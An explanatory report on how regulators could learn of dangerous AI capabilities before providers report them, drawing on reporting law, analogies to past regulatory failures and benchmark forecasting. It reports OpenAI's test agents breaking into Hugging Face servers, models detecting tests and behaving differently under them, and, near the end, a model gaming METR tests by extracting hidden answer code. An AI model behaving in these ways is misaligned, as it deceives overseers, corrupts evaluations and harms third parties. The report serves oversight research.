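# How a regulator can notice a dangerous AI capability before the provider reports it

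## What do AI providers have to report, and why might a regulator need to know sooner?

A few companies build the most advanced AI models, which are general-purpose systems that write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. The provider of a model is the company that develops it and then offers it to others, uses it itself, or both. The European Union and several American states now oversee providers by law, but regulators get most of their information about a model from its provider, which trains the model, tests it first and chooses what to write about it. Regulators need other sources to learn of a danger before the provider reports it, or if the provider never does.

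A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if people misused the model or lost control of it, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a set of commitments that providers can sign, lists capabilities separately from what models tend to do. Its fourteen capabilities include both evading human oversight and handling images and audio, so knowing that a model has a listed capability isn't very useful without knowing the level of that capability. A model that guesses a weak password and a model that takes over a well-defended corporate network both have some offensive cyber capability, but only the second should worry a government.

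Two kinds of public body look for dangerous capabilities. Regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, have legal powers over providers. (In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general sues providers that break the law.) Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine models but cannot compel providers to do anything. An institute can therefore know about a dangerous capability when the regulator with the power to act on it does not.

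### From capability to harm

A dangerous capability can involve five events. First, the model gains the capability, usually during training and perhaps without anyone knowing. The provider then discovers it and reports it. Next, people outside the company become able to see it, most often because the model goes on sale. Finally, someone is harmed. The order can vary, and harm sometimes comes before the report. A provider can also learn of the capability from the harm it causes.

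The gaps between these moments can be long. Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, charts the company's progress. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, identified three points on the charts as unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above the best model Anthropic sells. About four months passed before the August model appeared publicly, and then only as a point on a chart.

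Lead time is the time between the regulator's first usable signal of a capability and the provider's report of it. It is negative if the report comes first. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, and OpenAI disclosed the attack that month. Less than a month after the disclosure, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's critical safety threshold, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If we count that statement as the report of the capability, a regulator that took the July news as evidence of what OpenAI's models could do had a lead time of a few weeks, while one that took no notice until September had a negative lead time.

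But OpenAI also supplied the July news, and if it had kept quiet, those few weeks might have been lost. So the source of a signal matters as much as its date. An independent signal is evidence that the provider did not produce or select and cannot withhold. The victim's own server logs would qualify, but the attacker's press statement does not, however candid it is.

### What providers must report

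In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report incidents involving general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for models at the frontier of capability whose harmful effects could spread widely. This duty is easily confused with Article 73, which covers incidents with high-risk AI systems; draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes the two. Article 55 sets no fixed deadline in days. The Code of Practice does, but it is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Google and OpenAI agreed to the Code in 2025 and Meta refused, the trade site ITPro reported. Providers that don't sign must still report incidents to the AI Office, but the Code's fixed deadlines don't apply to them.

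California's governor signed *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

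The UK and the US federal government rely on promises from AI providers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the early ones: some providers offered the UK government early or priority access to models, and several told the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations. President Biden imposed a federal reporting duty by executive order for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the research group Epoch AI notes that the order is now defunct. As of August 2026, the United States had no federal AI safety statute, according to the commentator Goryachev.

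| Rules | What the provider reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | AI Office; national authorities where applicable | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Serious incidents, first report | Same | 2 days (critical infrastructure disrupted), 5 (serious cybersecurity breach), 10 (death), 15 (serious harm to health, rights, property or environment), from learning of the model's involvement |
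| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Model Report on risks and safeguards | AI Office | By market release; up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts the provider's good faith and gets an interim report |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| California SB 53 (large providers) | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule that the provider sets |
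| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary: early access to models | UK government | None |
| US federal government | Voluntary: capabilities and limitations | No fixed recipient | None |

Most of these deadlines run from a release or an incident, and none requires a provider to report a dangerous capability within a fixed number of days of discovering it. If a company finds in March that its new model can break into hardened networks, and plans to release the model in September, it can in principle wait until September to tell the AI Office and still comply with every dated duty in the table.

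There are partial exceptions. California's quarterly summaries cover models that a company uses only internally. Under the Code, a signatory must also give the AI Office its unredacted safety framework, which must include estimates of when the company expects to build a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far. These estimates give the regulator advance warning, but they are the provider's own forecasts.

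Incident reports can contain little detail. In California, a report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. New York's list appears nearly identical, based on a summary by IRMI, an insurance publisher. The Code calls for much more, including a root-cause analysis that covers the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. But providers can leave that analysis for a later report, and the final report is due 60 days after they resolve the incident.

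### Why a report can come late, or never

The most innocent reason a provider might not report a capability is that it has not found it. Testers see only what they manage to draw out of a model. They try to bring out the most it can do with better prompts, added tools, more computing power or further training, which is called elicitation. A poor result may mean that the model is weak or that the testers stopped too soon, and they cannot tell which from the test alone. What the model can do also changes after release, because customers connect it to new tools. No reporting law can fix this, because providers cannot report capabilities they don't know about. An independent signal can, and it is most useful here, as long as someone outside the company can use the model.

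A provider may also find the capability and judge it to be below its own threshold. SB 53 leaves each large provider to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and under the Code each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies could therefore get the same test result and only one of them treat it as alarming. An independent signal gives the regulator facts it can use to dispute a company's judgment, but the regulator still has to decide where the threshold should be, because a test result can't determine that.

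Providers also have reasons to wait, because a report can help competitors, invite lawsuits or hold up a launch. When the evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and the company's worry may well be sincere, but readers outside the company cannot check those conclusions against that evidence.

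Penalties discourage delay, but only weakly. A large provider that fails to report under SB 53 faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and the penalty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A single violation therefore costs less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates stricter rules, but the text of the statute supports this point. An independent signal is a good remedy for deliberate delay because it reaches the regulator whether or not the company is ready to report, and a company that expects the regulator to find out anyway gains less by waiting.

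Finally, the provider may have no duty to report at all. The Hugging Face attack showed this within a year of SB 53's signing. On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The definitions make that unsurprising. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

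- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the trained parameters) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

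An intrusion that hurts nobody and costs less than a billion dollars could qualify only as deception of the developer. The Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches looks like a much better fit. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack without being obliged to and then asked California to strengthen the law, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases. These disclosures speak well of the companies, but they also mean that California heard about the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

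The duty to report also depends on how much computation was used to train the model. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and providers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with smaller ones. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this figure includes later rounds of training. SB 53 counts those rounds too, so these models appear to fall outside the reporting duty. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition. Until the law changes, the regulator can learn of a dangerous model below the threshold from an independent signal, but that does not give it the power to demand a report.

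### Better reports, or other sources

One response is to widen the duty to report. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a scheme called responsible reporting. Providers would report evidence of dangerous capabilities as a category of its own, whether or not an incident had occurred, along with near misses, in which harm could have happened but didn't. Governments, other providers and independent experts would receive this information, but commercially sensitive details, such as the design of upcoming training runs, would go only to governments. A provider would get other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own, which gives each company an incentive to be candid.

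The scheme would remove much of the delay between discovery and report, and SB 53 takes a smaller step in the same direction. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53's logic as trusting companies to manage risk and disclose their evidence while public bodies check the claims. It argues that California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Neither approach helps with a capability that the provider has missed, because both rely on the provider to look first.

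In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to continuously measure and monitor what AI systems can do and what effects they have. They argued that lawmaking moves more slowly than AI, and that a government already taking these measurements could quickly spot a new threat, whether a strategically important capability or a harmful system already in use. They suggested starting with pilot projects. Because the government would do the measuring, it could find capabilities that a provider hasn't discovered or hasn't reported. But it can measure only the models and data it can access, and the provider controls access to both for an unreleased model.

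A detection channel is a route by which evidence of a capability reaches the regulator, and there are five besides the provider's own report. Trends in public benchmark scores may show a capability approaching before any model has it. Incident reports from victims, journalists and other third parties record what models have already done. Researchers and insiders can raise an alarm about something they have found or seen, and whistleblower laws protect some of them. Usage data shows what people are doing with models, and in what volume. The regulator can also test models itself, or have a government testing institute do it.

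## Why have regulators in other fields learned of hazards late?

Regulators of cars, nuclear material, aircraft and medicines also get most of their information from the organisations they oversee. Each field has had a serious failure: Volkswagen's diesel cars, Iraq's nuclear programme, the Boeing 737 MAX and the painkiller Vioxx. Investigators later obtained internal emails, trial data and sworn testimony about these failures, so we can often date both the first evidence of the hazard and the regulator's response.

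### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States, and another from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell it in California. The manufacturer runs the emissions tests and submits the results, and the EPA repeats some of them in its own laboratory. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a schedule of speeds, which lasts 1,874 seconds for the main test. Because the schedule is fixed and public, results from different cars are comparable, but a car's software can also detect the test.

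Volkswagen wrote software to detect emissions tests, known in American law as a defeat device. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed a statement of facts with the Justice Department. According to that statement, its engineers were designing a diesel for the American market in 2006 when their supervisors realised that it could not both meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. The engineers wrote software that compared the car's movements with the published test schedules. The emissions controls ran fully when the two matched and at reduced strength otherwise, when the car emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. In 2012 some customers' cars began to break down, and the engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They added a check for movement of the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is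 tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the check in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

The researchers who exposed the scheme weren't looking for cheating. Diesel cars in Europe were emitting more on the road than in the laboratory, and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It expected to find good examples in America, where limits were stricter. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, put the award for the project at about $69,000. In spring 2013, their team at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable analysers and drove them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove one to Seattle and back.

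*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that two Volkswagens exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit on the road, one emitting 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. Both had passed the standard test in CARB's laboratory, emitting about half the limit or less. The third car, a BMW, met the standard on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly roads. The team warned against generalising from three cars. But the gap between the road and laboratory results was far too large to be measurement error, and the team had checked its portable equipment against CARB's.

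The team presented its data in March 2014 and delivered its final report that May. Volkswagen admitted the defeat device on 3 September 2015, and the EPA issued its public notice of violation on 18 September. The regulators had about sixteen months between the final report and the admission, and they spent most of that time asking Volkswagen to explain the results. Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical issues. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall of nearly half a million cars, but CARB tested the repaired cars and found them still over the limit, as a member of Congress recounted in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2016). A threat to withhold certificates for the 2016 models finally worked. At a meeting on 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that the cars controlled emissions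 differently when tested on rollers.

CARB's handling of the group's larger 3.0-litre engines shows how much time it could have saved by testing the cars itself. In January 2015 it refused to certify them until Audi, the Volkswagen subsidiary that built them, confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. Audi gave a false assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. On 25 September, after the scandal broke, CARB told all manufacturers that it would test for defeat devices itself. By 2 November, less than six weeks later, it had found evidence of one in the 3.0-litre cars, according to its letter to Volkswagen (CARB, 2015).

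The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) lists three reasons the agency gave for missing the fraud. Diesels were a tiny share of American cars and didn't seem to merit special attention, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software as the law required, and the EPA relied entirely on standard tests to confirm manufacturers' results. Outside experts told the auditors that there was no clear red flag. That seems generous, because the EPA had been dealing with defeat devices since 1973 and had caught Volkswagen with two undisclosed ones in 1974. After cases involving Ford and Honda in 1998, the EPA required manufacturers to disclose and justify every device that alters emissions controls. That rule could catch an honest mistake, but a company that meant to cheat would not disclose the device.

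After 2015 the EPA added "special testing", which uses variations on the standard test schedules, new schedules, and measurements on the road. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in some of its diesel vehicles. In Europe, a European Commission group was already adding road tests to the approval rules before the scandal. ICCT (2014) collected road measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, and nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to that group. By then Volkswagen had been selling the cars involved in the scandal for years. The American cases covered about 590,000 vehicles, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

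### Iraq's nuclear programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep their promises not to build nuclear weapons. Before the 1990s it relied mainly on audits, in which a country declared its nuclear material and inspectors confirmed that the material was still there. In Iraq, inspectors visited twice a year and saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, all at the Tuwaitha research centre. Thorne (1992), one of the chief inspectors, says in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated about the rest for years, but inspectors had no hard information about it.

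Iraq had been secretly working on a bomb since the early 1980s. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, while a weapon typically needs around 90%, so the main task is enrichment. Iraq's leading method used calutrons, which separate the isotopes with large magnets. The United States had abandoned calutrons after the Second World War, and some commentators called the method obsolete. Thorne objected that particle accelerators had since improved the underlying technology, and that a country that wants a bomb may not care about cost.

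Inspectors got wider access only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In April the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything and admit inspectors, and Iraq replied that it had no weapons-usable material. The first team arrived in May and quickly located most of the declared material, but in the suspect buildings it found only stripped rooms and burned records. At another site, Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose.

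Intelligence agencies supplied the next evidence. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors left, and veterans of America's wartime calutron programme studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. A second team went to the military camp where Iraq had taken the discs, which were calutron magnets, but guards kept the team out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. Next time, the inspectors arrived at another camp without warning. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

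On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium. The IAEA had missed the programme for about a decade. A former inspector's assessment on exportcontrols.info says the enrichment programme was expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, so without the war inspectors might have learned of it too late.

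The old inspections had accounted for Iraq's declared material, as required, but this didn't show whether Iraq also had undeclared material. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Asculai, 2002) attributes the reform that followed largely to the discovery that it did. In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each country can sign. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can go to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or in some cases two hours' notice if they are already on a site.

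Inspectors can also take environmental samples. They wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the dust. Enrichment plants shed microscopic particles, and a single particle with too much uranium-235 is evidence that someone enriched uranium there or brought enriched uranium in. Some of the dust remains after the machines are removed. The IAEA could already sample wherever its inspectors had access, and the Protocol extended sampling beyond declared locations, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, explains. Analysts compare the results and each country's declarations with open-source information such as satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and news reports. If they find a discrepancy, the agency can ask about it and request a visit.

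Under the older agreements, inspectors could say whether a country had diverted material it had declared. Where the Protocol is fully in force, according to the IAEA, these powers also let them draw conclusions about whether a country has undeclared material or activities. The Protocol's main weakness is that countries can refuse to sign it, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

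### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. The law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who assess designs on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. Airline travel became extremely safe under this old arrangement. But the arrangement relies on those employees and their company to tell the FAA when something important changes.

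The important change on the 737 MAX was to flight-control software called MCAS. The plane's large engines could push its nose up in some manoeuvres, and MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed turns, where it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It could activate on a reading from a single external sensor, and if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

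In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Designers normally assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In its final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result, but found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

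The FAA knew that MCAS existed. In 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff also knew about its 2016 expansion, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator time, so it had a strong commercial reason to keep training short. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022. The training officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of their 2017 report, and many airline pilots had never heard of it.

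A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor triggered its MCAS flight-control software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

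China grounded the plane the next day, and the European regulator did so a day later. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents. The aircraft broadcast their positions and a separate company's satellites picked them up, so the tracking data was an independent signal, but it existed only because two planes had crashed.

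Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event, and the FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020. A month later, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. It also restricted what the FAA could delegate on new and critical designs, and required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who do the delegated work. Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not certify aircraft without it.

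### Vioxx

Drug regulators have a better view of the companies they oversee than the EPA or the FAA had. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees clinical trials and their results at roughly the same time as the company running them. The FDA received the crucial evidence about Vioxx early, but the drug stayed on sale for four more years.

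The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Its selling point was that it was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. To demonstrate this, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. The stomach results were good, but 20 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. Merck gave the main results to the FDA in June 2000. The FDA had the full figures, but an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks, because three had happened after a cut-off date. The journal's editors later published an expression of concern about the article.

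Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts and that Vioxx had not harmed them. The VIGOR trial could not settle the question because it had no placebo group. Some protection was plausible, since aspirin, a related drug, reduces heart attacks, but naproxen would have had to be remarkably protective to account for a fivefold difference. FDA advisers discussed the results in February 2001. The FDA had no power to order new wording for a drug already on sale, so it had to negotiate with Merck at length, and the warning on the label did not change until April 2002.

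Another Merck trial, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, settled the matter. This trial did have a placebo group, and the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was almost twice as high on Vioxx as on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. In *The Lancet* that year, Peter Jüni and colleagues combined the existing trials and found that the extra risk of heart attack was already statistically clear by the end of 2000.

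David Graham, an FDA scientist, had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion from medical records that Merck didn't control. Graham's team studied about 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer that also runs hospitals, and compared people who had serious heart disease with similar people who didn't. Members taking high doses of Vioxx had about three and a half times the risk of those taking a competing drug, Celebrex. The team estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors' reports were unlikely to reveal the risk, because doctors report only some side effects and because a heart attack in an older patient with arthritis doesn't look unusual.

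Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA power to order label changes and further studies after approval. It also told the agency to build a system for checking drug safety in the records of at least 100 million people by July 2012. The resulting system, Sentinel, uses records held by insurers and health systems, and drug manufacturers play no part in it. Each organisation converts its records to a common format. When the FDA has a question, such as how often people on a given drug are admitted to hospital with bleeding, it sends every organisation the same program. They run it on their own computers and return mostly totals, so patients' files stay where they are.

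Sentinel can also dispel a false alarm. After the blood thinner Pradaxa went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012 it used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of Pradaxa with new users of warfarin, the older treatment, and found that bleeding did not appear to be more common on Pradaxa. The most likely reason for the many reports was that doctors pay more attention to a new drug. With only the reports, a regulator might have frightened patients away from a useful medicine.

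### What caused the delays

Each delay consists of the time it took for evidence to come from outside the organisation's control, or at least to reach the regulator, and the time it then took for someone to act on it.

| Case | What the regulator relied on | Wait for usable evidence | Wait for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Published laboratory tests and the company's disclosures | About 5 years from the first sales | 16 months, to the EPA's notice |
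| Iraq | Inspections of declared sites | About 10 years | Weeks, to Iraq's July 1991 declaration |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | 17 months from entry into service; about 6 years from Boeing's simulator result | 4½ months, to the grounding |
| Vioxx | Merck's trials and explanations | 13 months from approval | Over 4 years, to Merck's withdrawal |

Better detection would have helped most in Iraq, where the inspectors had almost no evidence. It would have helped much less with Vioxx, because the FDA already had a worrying result but lacked the legal power, and perhaps the will, to make the manufacturer act. Volkswagen's regulators needed a better test, and they also needed to challenge the company's explanations sooner.

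The Volkswagen case applies fairly directly to AI. Providers can tune a model to do well on a published test, and models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. A model can also learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone programming it to, so a gap between its behaviour in tests and in use would not prove that the provider had cheated. (The EPA likewise accepts that a defeat device in a car can result from poor design.) As with cars, a regulator can vary its tests and keep some of them secret, and rerunning a test on a model costs far less than testing a car on the road.

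Road testing has no equally easy equivalent for AI models. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, so the researchers only had to drive it to measure them. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might answer millions of ordinary questions without showing any sign of it. Someone has to ask for that help, and ask skilfully, to reveal the capability.

A regulator that examines only the models a provider has released or chosen to report is in much the same position as the inspectors in Iraq. But it has no equivalent of enriched uranium dust to look for, because a capability leaves no residue in the building where a model was trained, and anyone holding the model can copy it without a trace. Large training runs use a lot of electricity, and the power supply at Tarmiya was one of the inspectors' best early clues. However, electricity use indicates at most how much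 computing was done, not what the model learned, and recent frontier models have needed less computing than outsiders assumed.

Delegation is, if anything, more extensive in AI than in aviation. The Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA had formal duties to it, and they worked to a shared standard under which a failure that could destroy the plane must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI provider's testers work only for the provider and use thresholds that it sets. Without an agreed scale for judging a risk, an auditor can't easily show that a company has misjudged it.

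Vioxx is the case I would expect AI regulators to repeat most easily, though that is a guess.

An early result is often ambiguous, and the company usually has an innocent explanation that takes time to rule out. California's response to the Hugging Face attack was somewhat similar, in that officials knew about the attack but it fell below the threshold for a report.

The speed of AI development makes all of these problems worse. The Volkswagens on the road changed little during the sixteen months of questions. At the rate Anthropic produces internal models, a regulator that spent sixteen months investigating one would finish several models later. Sentinel also depends on large numbers of people taking the same unchanging drug and suffering harms that doctors already record. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators generally know which harms to look for, since many drugs strain the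 liver, for example, and there are established ways to measure the damage. They argue that AI fits this kind of regulation poorly because its harms are harder to foresee and the product is harder even to define.

Because these four cases are all failures, they don't show how often published tests or delegated checks work. The EPA's standard tests, for example, have presumably kept many dirty cars off the road. The causes also look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time. Other failures may be missing because nobody discovered them. SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, describes how South Africa built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and announced this in 1993. If South Africa had said nothing, the programme might still be only a rumour.

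North Korea is a case of timely detection. Former inspectors interviewed in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the American government laboratory PNNL, count it with Iraq and South Africa among the events that led to the Additional Protocol. In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant. One isotope in plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples gave several different dates, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once and might have more than it had declared.

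The IAEA found the discrepancy within months of its first inspections in North Korea, 14 years before the country tested a bomb. In February 1993 it demanded access to two more sites, using American satellite images as evidence. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

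## Can public benchmark trends show a dangerous capability coming?

Researchers outside the AI companies test most major models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and publish the scores. A regulator can read these scores without asking a provider, and can extend the trend to estimate when models will reach a level that worries it.

### From a score to a date

To turn scores into a warning, a forecaster first chooses a proxy for the dangerous capability, such as breaking into a practice computer, because nobody can test a model by letting it attack a real hospital. A good proxy often measures a precursor capability, a simpler skill that models gain before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably be able to find a flaw in a single program before it can take over a whole network. The forecaster then fits a curve to past scores, decides what score would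 mean danger, and works out when the curve will reach it.

Suppose the measure is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles at a steady rate, then

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the length today, t is the number of months from now and d is the doubling time in months. The time until the model reaches a threshold H* is d × log2(H*/H0).

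Say the best model can do 2-hour tasks, the doubling time is 4 months, and experts think a model that can do 16-hour tasks could carry out a serious attack alone. Going from 2 hours to 16 takes three doublings, so the model crosses the threshold in 12 months. Small changes in the assumptions move the date a lot:

| Assumption | Months from now to crossing |
|---|---|
| 2 hours today, 4-month doubling, 16-hour threshold | 12 |
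| Doubling time is 3 months | 9 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 21 |
| Today's model can really do 4-hour tasks | 8 |
| Danger starts at 32 hours | 16 |
| In month 4 a new model does 8-hour tasks, when the trend predicted 4 | 8 |

In the last case, a regulator that thought in month 4 that it had eight months left would have only four. Getting the threshold or the starting point wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by one doubling time, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the threshold. If today's figure is between 1 and 4 hours and the doubling time is between 3 and 5 months, the trend could cross the threshold in anywhere from 6 to 20 months, so a regulator that needs six months to prepare should start at once.

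The 16-hour danger threshold is the hardest number to defend because it is a judgment about what attackers need, while the doubling time comes from data.

### METR's time horizons

The example is based on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long each one takes. Each model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. This length measures difficulty by human working time, and a model usually finishes the same tasks several times faster than a person.

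METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter. For cyberattacks, the 50% horizon is probably the better guide, since an attacker can often try again. A model that succeeds half the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

The trend has become steeper. METR's original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 revision, calculated that they were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's latest update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, and finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

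These figures are much less precise than they look. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the danger threshold were 16 hours, the model could have been anywhere from a third of the threshold to four times it. METR was also running out of sufficiently long tasks. It had 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

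A month later, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measurement of its time horizon was unreliable because it depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.
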